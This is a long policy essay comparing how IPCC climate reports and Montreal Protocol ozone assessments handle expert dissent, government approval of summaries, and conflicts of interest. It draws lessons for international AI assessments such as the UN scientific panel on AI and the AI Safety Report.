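Confidence scales make a report's wording consistent. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A middle rating can therefore mean either that experts agree on what thin evidence shows or that they disagree about strong evidence. Both situations are common in AI, so authors should report evidence and agreement separately. The UN Panel's first report uses no confidence scale.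 In 2024 Bengio wanted the next Safety Report to be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were, which would be a step towards a confidence scale.

Ranges are easy to understand, but readers need to know what they cover. The IPCC's sea-level range of 18 to 59 centimeters described the results of a set of models, but many people took it for the full range of possible outcomes. The UN Panel's economic forecasts have a related problem. Some are for productivity and others for total output, so part of the spread reflects different measures more than different opinions.

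Footnotes are easy to add and appear next to the sentence in dispute, where a busy official might see them. They suit factual corrections and short objections, but a dispute about how AI systems will behave in five years needs more space.

A signed minority statement gives dissenters room to set out their evidence. Hulme reports that people rarely use the IPCC's option to write a minority report. Dissenting in public takes effort and can annoy colleagues, and it is harder still for scientists whose employers might object, as Canadian cod scientists found. A right to dissent therefore isn't enough, and the critics of consensus that Hulme describes want assessments to actively encourage minority reports.

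Structured surveys avoid much of this pressure because experts answer the same questions privately. The UN Panel could survey its own 40 members in an afternoon, and the Safety Report's team could ask its 100 or so contributors. Surveying a wider group of researchers would be more informative but take longer. Groups chosen in different ways could give very different answers, so authors should publish how they selected respondents.

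Assessments should also publish the exact survey questions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a median survey answer of about 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text describes this as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include other causes. A contribution of that size from AI would be large, but if the figure is for all productivity growth, AI's effect might be small.

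For AI, a short private survey combined with brief written reasons would probably work best. The survey would show how many experts hold each view, which the Safety Report's wording doesn't, and the reasons would show what evidence might change their minds. Probabilities for events that have never happened are rough guesses. A survey wouldn't make them more accurate, but it would stop authors from presenting one guess as everybody's.

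### How published dissent can be misused

The best argument for consensus is that opponents of a policy can use any sign of disagreement to delay it. Hulme notes that defenders and critics of the IPCC often both assume that proper science ends in unanimity. For someone who believes this, a single dissenter discredits a finding. Companies that want to avoid AI regulation could quote a minority statement for years after most experts had stopped taking it seriously.

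Experiments give some support to this worry. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found that even modest dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental measures. Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, gave all participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

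Koehler's result is a problem for signed minority statements, because a vivid page from two dissenters could outweigh an accurate count of 38 to 2 with readers. Neither experiment tested government officials, who have advisers and more time to read. But officials also learn about assessments from the news, and journalists like conflict. When the interim Safety Report came out in 2024, Computer Weekly's headline was *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

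But hiding disagreement doesn't prevent misuse. In IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, a scientist complained that Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of costly climate policies, was citing the IPCC's consensus range to argue that sea-level rise was not a serious problem. The caveat about ice sheets was elsewhere in the report, and officials and reporters treated the range as complete. People who want to delay action can use a reassuring consensus at least as easily as a dissenting footnote.

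Concealed disagreement can also come out later. If a member of the UN Panel told a newspaper that a third of the group had doubted a finding, readers would reasonably wonder what else the members had kept quiet. Such a story would do less damage to an assessment that had always published its disagreements. Some of the philosophers Hulme discusses argue that credible minority views even increase the authority of science, because they show that the process was fair. That is plausible for governments that felt excluded from an assessment, but the experiments suggest it may not hold for the general public.

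When experts disagree, the summary for policymakers could give the number on each side and leave the arguments to the chapters, where readers are more likely to weigh them against the evidence. The assessment could also require a minority statement to cite research and answer the majority's main points, and print a short reply from the majority beside it. This would make it harder for a member to dissent only to please a government or an employer.

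An assessment could also require a minimum number of signatures, such as four out of 40, to keep out views that almost nobody shares. But a lone scientist with an early warning, as Mercer was in 1978, would fail this test. Footnotes could remain open to any single member who can support an objection with evidence.

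## What government approval has changed in climate reports

Governments have approved IPCC summaries line by line for decades, so researchers can compare the authors' drafts with the approved texts. Delegates have had some findings deleted and others weakened, but they have also pushed authors to explain their findings better. Approval can therefore make a summary clearer overall even if it removes a fact that one government dislikes.

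### Longer, and clearer in some ways

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studied the eight summaries of the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. It compared the draft of each summary that governments received for comment with the final version. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from about 8,300 words to 10,500.

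Government approval had mixed effects on readability. Half of the summaries became easier to read on a simple measure based on word and sentence length. Most connected their ideas more clearly after approval, and five used more concrete words. On several measures, the summaries were about as readable as professionally edited ones from the World Bank and the US government, although they contained more abstract jargon.

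Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the approval meeting, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 at the meeting. The table gives the main purposes of the changes at each stage.

| Purpose of the change | Before the meeting | At the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
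| Scientific rigor | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

Written comments mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous, while the approval meeting added more of the examples and details that governments wanted. This supports the claim that approval makes a summary more useful to governments.

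The researchers were judging a process they knew from the inside. One of them, Chris Field, co-chaired the group that wrote this summary and called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Inside knowledge helps explain why a phrase changed, but it could also lead a researcher to record a political concession as an improvement in clarity. The 2014 impacts summary was also one of the easier cases, since it lost only about one word for every eight it gained.

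Passages on politically sensitive findings usually got longer during government approval. One example is the finding that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to total emissions in the 2013 summary, and it was reportedly the last part governments approved. The summary's authors had expected resistance and prepared for it. By Mach and colleagues' count, the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

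Two summaries lost much more text. The 2007 summary on impacts lost about one word for every two it gained, and the 2014 summary on mitigation (ways to limit climate change) lost one for every three it gained. Both approval meetings were especially tense. Mach and colleagues accept that cuts on this scale may distort a summary.

### The 2014 mitigation summary

Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary. Governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and many expected the summary to affect those talks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the week in detail.

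The authors' draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's emissions. Brigitte Knopf explains in a post on the climate science blog RealClimate that this was sensitive because, over the previous ten years, emissions had stagnated in high-income countries and risen in upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil.

A contact group argued about the categories over three days. The authors said that researchers widely used income, that it predicted emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that four groups kept similar countries together. Some developing countries replied that income at a single date does not reflect a country's past emissions, and that World Bank categories should not be used in climate policy. They suggested other groupings, such as developed and developing countries, or the five regions used in the full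 report. The authors objected that these would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods, and to keep nearly the same four groups. Several countries refused. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, then proposed deleting the disputed material, and the delegates agreed. They removed:

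- a figure showing carbon dioxide emissions by region;
- two sets of charts showing total greenhouse gas emissions, and their trends, by income group;
- a figure comparing the carbon dioxide that each income group emitted on its own territory with the amount caused by what it consumed;
- two paragraphs on emissions by region and income group, including emissions per person, and part of a paragraph on growth in different sectors.

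Many delegates regretted losing the consumption figure. It could have helped some of the countries that objected. Factories in middle-income countries make many goods for richer ones, and counting by consumption assigns the emissions from those goods to the countries that buy them.

One country asked that the summary at least refer readers to the relevant chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and the delegates deleted two chapter references as well. Germany failed to add a sentence stating that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010.

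Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name every country that opposed the income groups. David Victor, one of the report's authors, told National Geographic (2014) that they included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. King's *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* reports that another author, the philosopher John Broome, described a coalition led by Saudi Arabia. Both men had lost the argument in Berlin, but the IPCC's official record confirms that Saudi Arabia had reservations about the income groups. Mexico, Madagascar and Saint Lucia joined the United States and the European Union in expressing concern about the deletions, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

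The section on international cooperation shrank too, from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on which it was based, complained publicly within days in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). In *Understanding the IPCC*, a later Resources post, he explained that governments had found the deleted passages inconsistent with their positions in the climate negotiations but had not questioned the science in them.

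The deleted findings stayed in the underlying chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer summary whose wording governments do not negotiate. IPCC authors edited the full report to match the approved summary, but Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, reports that the material cut from the summary remained there unchanged. Approval therefore left the findings in the scientific record but made them harder to find. This is still a serious loss for officials who read only the summary, because the full report runs to more than 2,000 pages.

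### What the authors wrote in *Science*

Three groups of the report's authors published different accounts of the Berlin meeting in the journal *Science* that July. Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, the most critical group, objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work and extensive review. But Victor did not think the IPCC could avoid the problem by keeping to uncontroversial science, because its conclusions are too closely tied to policy.

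Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that it gives governments some ownership of the summary, and that shielding report authors from politics would probably make their work less relevant. They thought report authors should pay more attention to the political meaning of how they present data.

Edenhofer and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers, who show the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. Edenhofer denied that the text had become a summary "by policymakers", according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He wanted the IPCC to find a way to include assessments of climate policies in approved summaries, and warned that it could otherwise become less relevant.

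Dubash and his co-authors were right that the choice of categories was partly political. A country's emissions can be measured, but someone has to decide which countries to group together, and that choice affects which of them look responsible. That was a good reason to show several groupings side by side, not to remove them all, but the delegates deleted the regional figure along with the income groups.

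### Weaker wording

Softening is harder to count than deletion, because a changed sentence may be weaker, more accurate or both. In Berlin, the authors' draft included a warning that even higher temperatures "cannot be excluded" because of uncertainty about how the climate responds. China suggested deleting the warning, and the delegates agreed. The summary kept a range of projected temperatures but no longer included the reminder that the outcome could be worse. The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in 2007 had the same problem.

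Another objection in Berlin made the text more informative. The draft attributed about 75% of the growth in annual emissions between 2000 and 2010 to energy supply and industry. Saudi Arabia, which exports oil, opposed singling out these two sectors. After informal talks, the delegates approved a more precise breakdown, with 47% from energy supply, 30% from industry, 11% from transport and 3% from buildings. The new text mentioned other sectors, as Saudi Arabia wanted, but still attributed most of the growth to energy supply and industry.

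One government can stop a summary from stating something plainly. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that, during the approval of the sixth assessment's synthesis report in 2023, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not go in. The summary still included the more general finding that human activities, mainly through greenhouse gas emissions, have unequivocally caused global warming. But general wording can matter later, as it did when the United Arab Emirates used an IPCC report to resist a fossil fuel phase-out.

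Some softening happens before delegates meet. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after repeated rounds of critical comments. Comments from expert reviewers can have this effect, as can those from governments, so abolishing the approval meeting alone would not prevent it.

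Written comments can also give some governments more influence than others. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) examined governments' comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. On average, the summary's authors changed the text in response to 31% of comments and deleted something in response to 8%. Many of these changes were useful. For example, the United States asked why solar power supplied less electricity than wind power from about the same installed capacity, and the summary's authors added an explanation.

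But the authors were more likely to accept a comment from a country where some of them worked. They accepted 37% of comments from the United States, which had the most authors. Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments pressure authors directly. They think authors may favor their home governments because governments influence appointments and research funding.

That explanation is uncertain. When Crippa and Bayer asked IPCC authors to judge comments in an experiment, it made no clear difference which country's government a comment came from. Crippa and Bayer suspect this was because each author had to decide alone and could not justify the decision by pointing to the full report. A simpler explanation is that authors and officials from the same country often know the same research and share the same concerns. Either way, countries with few authors are at a disadvantage even if no government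 has a veto.

### Whether governments use approved summaries more

Mach and colleagues state that government approval gives a summary more influence than the full report. Roughly two weeks after governments approved the impacts summary, Field told the Berlin meeting that people had downloaded it about 150,000 times. But a short summary would attract more readers than a report of a thousand pages or more even without government approval.

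A fairer test would compare the approved summary with the Technical Summary, which covers the same science without negotiated wording. Researchers could count how often ministries, courts and negotiators cite each one, allowing for differences in length and publicity. Nobody appears to have done this. Most of the evidence that approval itself increases use comes from IPCC authors and delegates, who know the process first-hand but have also spent years working on it.

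Approval also does not ensure that politicians understand the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that British MPs underestimate how soon global emissions must start to fall. It also notes that researchers know little about whether parliamentarians understand the summaries' main messages. The officials who negotiate a summary may understand it well, but they are a small part of any government.

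The best evidence that approved reports matter is indirect. Governments send thousands of comments and argue through the night over single sentences, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected nobody to use the text. But expecting people to use it also gives governments a reason to keep inconvenient findings out.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments must also agree on when the IPCC publishes its reports. They have failed at six meetings in a row to set dates for the three main reports of the seventh assessment, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. They disagree on whether all three should be ready for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters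 of later publication. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

The countries that want more time have a reasonable argument about the workload. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in time for the stocktake would give them less than three years. Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules, which would finish the last report between September 2028 and July 2029. Under all four, only the report on physical science would be out by June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends.

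The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries thought certain spending plans favored a particular schedule. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC would have had to stop some of its work. Governments agreed on a partial budget on 4 December, after a three-day online meeting. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the budget a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten could take part.

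Governments postponed the timetable decision to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said that the reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. The countries that wanted later publication may therefore get it without persuading the others.

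This deadlock comes from the rule that governments must decide by consensus, which also applies to summaries. Line-by-line approval did not cause it, since the reports are still being drafted. The UN Panel is safer from such a deadlock because the General Assembly already requires it to report every year.

### What the climate record implies for AI

In Berlin, the delegates kept the finding that global emissions had continued to grow but deleted the parts that compared groups of countries. An AI summary would probably also be most vulnerable to losing its comparisons, such as each country's share of computing power or how well different companies' safeguards work. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments would have the most reason to use a consensus rule to remove them.

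The two governments might argue over a chart that made one of them look worse. But both want their AI industries to grow, so both could prefer a milder sentence about a future risk.

Approval would also take up much of an annual cycle. Governments were already discussing a draft of the 2014 mitigation summary in December 2013 and approved the final text in April 2014. The UN Panel wrote its entire first report in about four months.

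An AI assessment could get much of the benefit of government approval from written comments. About two-thirds of the changes to the 2014 impacts summary came before the approval meeting, including most of those that improved clarity and rigor. A meeting between authors and officials, without a vote, might add some policy-relevant examples like those that delegates requested at the approval meeting. But authors might respond less to officials' requests than IPCC authors do, because IPCC authors need every government's agreement.

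The authors would need to guard against favoring their own governments. Most of the Safety Report's authors work in North America or Europe, so comments from governments there may have an advantage. Authors from other countries could check the replies to each government's comments.

If governments do insist on approving an AI summary, the rules should specify what happens when they cannot agree. The authors' wording could stay in, with a note naming the governments that object and a reference to the relevant chapter. In Berlin, this would have kept the emissions figures in the summary and put Saudi Arabia's objections beside them.

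## Ozone assessments: influence without government approval of the text

Governments do not vote on the wording of ozone assessments, so delegates could not have deleted a figure from one the way they did in Berlin. Governments choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers, and scientists write the text. Governments have still tightened the ozone treaty several times with the help of these reports, so the reports are the best precedent for an influential assessment that scientists control. How well the precedent applies to AI depends on why governments listened.

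Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine from chemicals such as methyl bromide, a fumigant that kills pests in soil and cargo, also destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

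### Rival reports, then a joint one

For about ten years after the 1974 warning, governments relied mostly on national assessments, which gave them little to agree on. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer if emissions stayed constant. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. British government scientists used similar models but stressed how uncertain they were. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, while European governments, whose companies exported CFCs, did much less, and each side could cite a report that supported its position.

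NASA then organized a joint assessment with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme and several other bodies. About 150 scientists contributed to the three volumes of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Edward Parson, who studies environmental law and policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the national reports had done little to move the negotiations, but this assessment did influence them. He thinks its main advantage was authority, because so many leading researchers had taken part that nobody could assemble a rival group of equal standing. Governments could still argue about what to do, but it was harder for them to dispute that growing CFC use would deplete ozone.

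Parson's explanation fits the timing. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement that set no limits on CFCs, and in 1987 they agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But between the two agreements the ozone hole alarmed the public, and the chemical company DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling. It is therefore hard to know how much the assessment contributed to the cuts.

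The joint ozone assessment also had strong American backing, since a US government agency led it and American diplomats were pressing for a treaty. The US government has kept its distance from both AI assessments, so even if most leading American researchers accept the findings, no comparable sponsor is bringing them into negotiations.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They based this decision mostly on predictions. Scientists had not yet established whether ozone was declining outside Antarctica, because satellite and ground instruments gave different results.

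The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, checked and corrected the records. In March 1988 it reported that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by roughly 2% to 3% since 1969, and that chlorine from human-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

Early that month, the chairman of DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks after the panel presented its findings, the company announced that it would phase out CFC production altogether. One of DuPont's own scientists had served on the panel, so its managers could ask someone they trusted whether the corrected data were sound.

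This is an unusually clear case of an assessment changing a decision, since DuPont reversed its position within weeks and cited the new evidence as its reason. DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a phase-out. CFCs were a small part of its business, the treaty already required cuts, and a complete phase-out would create a market for the substitutes it was developing. The panel's findings probably determined when DuPont acted, and the prospect of selling substitutes made that decision much easier.

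### How governments put their questions

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review their controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Governments convene expert panels that report back to them. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the consequences for health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes and their costs. Because the panels are separate, a dispute about the price of a new refrigerant doesn't delay the findings on ozone.

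The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which the US agency NOAA hosts for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, shows how governments can influence an assessment without approving its text. Governments agreed on the questions at a meeting in Rome in November 2019 and set a deadline of 31 December 2022. They listed eight topics for the science panel, including how the emissions that countries report compare with the amounts measured in the air, and how proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight would affect the ozone layer.

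The scientists answered the question about cooling the planet with their first chapter on spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. They found that large-scale spraying could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery. They left ethics and governance to others because these were beyond the chapter's scope.

The scientists could also raise issues outside the governments' list, because governments used the same decision to ask all three panels to report any other development the panels considered significant. The co-chairs can also bring new scientific issues to the treaty's annual meetings (WMO, *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*, 2026).

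Governments ask narrower questions between the main reports. In 2022, according to IISD, an environmental policy institute, they set the terms for the technology panel's study of how much money the treaty's fund for developing countries would need from 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years. Governments negotiate the total after the experts supply estimates.

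### Who writes the science report

Four co-chairs ran the science panel's 2022 assessment. They considered experts suggested by governments, then formed a steering committee that proposed authors and reviewers. In November 2020 they invited many scientists and policymakers to comment on a draft outline. Officials could therefore influence the report's structure almost two years before it was finished.

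More than 100 experts reviewed the first drafts and sent over 3,500 comments. Each chapter had review editors, who checked that its authors had dealt with the comments properly. In all, about 230 scientists from 30 countries took part.

The last stage is the most interesting for AI assessments. In July 2022, 74 lead authors, review editors, reviewers and invited experts met in Geneva for five days to finish the Executive Summary, which the steering committee had drafted. They went through it line by line, as government delegates do with an IPCC summary. The summary therefore had to satisfy some of the people who had criticized the chapters, but no country's delegation could insist on a change.

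The 2026 assessment has followed a similar process. NOAA's timetable begins with a discussion paper in 2024 and includes two rounds of outside review, but no stage at which governments approve the text. Scientists could cite only papers accepted for publication by 1 June 2026. That rule would be hard to copy in AI, where researchers often rely on work that has not been peer reviewed. The Executive Summary is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page says the full report will be released at the end of 2026.

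Governments still have influence over the assessments even though they do not vote on the text. Two of the four co-chairs of the 2026 assessment work for US government agencies, and governments pay for most of the satellites and measuring stations that the science depends on. A government that disliked the findings could cut this funding, but it would have to do so openly, and scientists from other countries could continue the work.

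### The technology panel and its industry experts

Governments have more control over who sits on the technology panel. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, governments nominate its members and together appoint them for up to four years. The panel has about 18 to 22 members, and roughly half should come from developing countries. People who currently represent a government under the treaty may not serve. Technical committees of about 20 people cover particular uses, such as foams. Their co-chairs appoint the other members after consulting the governments concerned.

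The members must work as individual experts and accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. They reach conclusions by consensus, but their reports "must reflect any minority views appropriately". The rule does not define "appropriately", so a dissenting view could get a page or a sentence. The rule is still stronger than the UN Panel's sign-off because it applies to individual findings.

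A committee's findings also have some protection from the panel above it. The technology panel can comment on a committee's final report, but it must pass the report to governments unchanged except for editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept.

Many members have worked for or with the industries they assess. Engineers who design refrigerators know which substitutes leak or catch fire, knowledge that environment ministry officials usually lack. Parson regards the involvement of industry experts as one of the treaty's great successes. In his account, companies sent good people partly because the committees helped them solve their technical problems, and governments got better information as a result.

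These experts may exaggerate the difficulty of giving up a chemical, or favor a substitute that their employer sells. The rules address this risk mainly through disclosure. Members must declare their interests every year, including patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and advice to a government on its treaty obligations, and must report any important change within 30 days. Anyone who withholds information because it is commercially confidential must stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject.

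The rules do not count a strong opinion as a conflict of interest. This is sensible, since a panel of people without opinions would have little expertise. The rules are instead meant to balance perspectives and affiliations.

The Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations on its *TEAP members* page. Marta Pizano, a co-chair of both the technology panel and its methyl bromide committee, declared work as an independent consultant, often for the agencies that help countries carry out the treaty, and involvement with users of methyl bromide. Such experience could bias a member, but it also makes the member useful to the committee. Publishing the declarations lets governments judge the potential for bias themselves.

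The procedure for excluding a member is weaker. If discussion fails to settle a possible conflict, the person can be removed from that part of the work only if three-quarters of the other panel members vote for it. On a panel of 20, removal needs 15 of the remaining 19 votes, so five sympathetic colleagues could prevent it. The threshold makes it harder for rivals to silence a member, but also harder to exclude someone with a real conflict.

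The panel and its committees admit no observers and show drafts only to members and other people they choose. But anyone may comment on a committee's report, and its co-chairs must reply.

Governments developed these rules over time, adopting the first terms in 1989 and the current version in 2012, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* records that, before adopting the current version, governments had asked the panel to revise its draft rules on excluding members in light of practice elsewhere. This is a precedent for giving the UN Panel provisional rules.

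### Comparing options without choosing one

The science panel helps governments choose by estimating what would happen if a particular emission stopped. The table shows four estimates from the 2022 assessment, the latest complete edition. "Recovery" here means the date when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, outside the tropics and polar regions, return to their 1980 level. The estimates assume that the emissions stop from 2023 and that countries otherwise comply fully with the treaty.

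| Emissions that stop | Recovery comes earlier by | What the treaty does about them now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All long-lived, human-made ozone-depleting substances | About 16 years | Limits most production, with exemptions |
| CFCs leaking from existing equipment and foam ("banks") | About 5 years | Limits new production, not the leaks |
| Ozone-depleting substances used to make other chemicals ("feedstocks") | Almost 4 years | Exempts this use |
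| Methyl bromide used to fumigate goods before shipping or in quarantine | About 2 years | Exempts this use |

The 16 years are an upper limit on what further controls could achieve. The three sources add up to about 11 years. Most of the difference comes from other substances, such as the halons still in old fire extinguishers, but the scientists warn that the effects of different measures don't always add up exactly.

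NOAA does not conclude from the table that CFC banks should come first, though a minister might. The assessment did not estimate how much of the CFC in old refrigerators and buildings could be collected, and it described destroying the banks as the most effective option only if technical feasibility is ignored. Ending the methyl bromide exemption would do less for the ozone layer, but could be easier or cheaper. Engineers and economists on the technology panel can advise on that, and governments must then weigh an earlier recovery against the cost to exporters and farmers.

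The estimates are also less precise than they look. Between the 2018 and 2022 editions, the expected recovery date moved back by several years, mostly because a new method gave larger estimates of the banks. The Executive Summary puts this delay at six years, while the summary of the relevant chapter says four. The two figures may rest on different comparisons, but a reader would struggle to work that out. A line-by-line check by 74 scientists therefore does not guarantee a clear text. Either delay is about as long as the time that destroying every CFC bank would save. According to the assessment, nobody could detect a change of a few years in the atmosphere, because natural variation in ozone is too large. The estimates are more useful for ranking the options than for predicting a recovery date.

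The scientists also compared these options with cutting nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas that comes largely from fertilizer and that the treaty doesn't cover. Cutting human emissions of it by 3% would add about a quarter as much ozone over the next few decades as ending all emissions of the controlled substances. Farming countries might not have welcomed that comparison in a text they had to approve.

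Scientists who assess fish stocks give governments similar tables, with a predicted result for each possible catch.

### Naming where the emissions come from

The clearest contrast with the Berlin meeting is the ozone assessment's treatment of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no new production for years, but measurements showed that global emissions rose from about 57,000 tonnes in 2012 to about 78,000 in 2017. The 2022 Executive Summary states that a large fraction of the unexpected emissions came from eastern China. If that sentence had been in an IPCC summary, China could have objected to it and perhaps had it removed.

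By 2020 emissions had dropped to about 47,000 tonnes, and NOAA attributes much of the decrease to eastern China. The assessment contributed little to this decrease because it appeared afterward. Researchers had already published the measurements, and pressure from other governments followed. But the episode shows that scientists can identify a source inside a powerful country without driving that country out of the process.

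### What governments have left undone

The methyl bromide exemptions caused the treaty's worst dispute over expert advice. The treaty ended most uses in richer countries in 2005 but allowed governments to request exemptions for "critical" uses with no workable alternative. The technology panel's methyl bromide committee assesses each request and recommends an amount, and governments decide. The United States asked to keep using more than a third of the amount it consumed in 1991, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Governments could not agree in Nairobi in November 2003 and held a special meeting in March 2004, where they granted most of the request.

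The committee was in a difficult position because it needed information about alternatives from growers and their governments, who wanted the exemptions. It also had to recommend a specific amount, which brought it closer to making the decision than the science panel ever comes. Over time the system did reduce these uses, and by NOAA's figures, critical-use exemptions fell by a factor of about 200 after 2005.

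Almost all remaining methyl bromide production, about 99%, is now for quarantine and shipping, uses that the Montreal Protocol does not limit. Production for these uses has stayed roughly level for two decades. Successive ozone assessments have reported to governments that ending it would make the ozone layer recover sooner, but governments have not ended it. They may have good reasons, since importing countries often demand fumigation to keep out pests. Even so, trusted assessments with a clear estimate of the benefit have had little effect on this decision for many years.

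Feedstocks are a similar case. Governments exempted them on the assumption that factories would release very little, but the amount in use rose by 75% between 2009 and 2019. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research finding that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Governments can also put off a decision by asking for more analysis. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The 2022 assessment estimated emissions in 2019 at about 17,200 tonnes, while countries' reports and other data on production and destruction suggested 2,200 tonnes. Governments asked both the science and technology panels about HFC-23, and both responded. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments considered the gap again at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, encouraged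 countries to share measurements voluntarily, and asked the science panel for further analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, which would help to show which countries the emissions come from.

Industry's preferred solutions have sometimes created new problems. Chemical companies replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which still damage ozone somewhat, and then with HFCs, which don't damage ozone but are often strong greenhouse gases. In the 1990s Greenpeace promoted refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead and accused the chemical industry of favoring products it could patent. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so companies also had safety reasons to prefer HFCs. Governments had to amend the treaty in Kigali in 2016 to reduce the use of HFCs. A technology panel with more independent engineers might have pushed them toward other substitutes sooner.

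### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ozone scientists could express both the danger and each measure's benefit in measurable amounts of ozone or chlorine, and check their predictions against decades of observations. In 2026 bad weather over Antarctica produced the seventh-largest ozone hole in 48 years of monitoring, but with so long a record, one bad year did not discredit the forecast. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that the long-term recovery is still on track.

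AI assessments have no such quantity. Researchers can measure computing power, the length of tasks AI agents complete, and the number of reported incidents, but none of these is a measure of risk. Evidence about AI is also harder for outsiders to get. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, which is how researchers found unreported CFC-11 emissions, whereas much of the evidence about AI models is inside the companies that build them.

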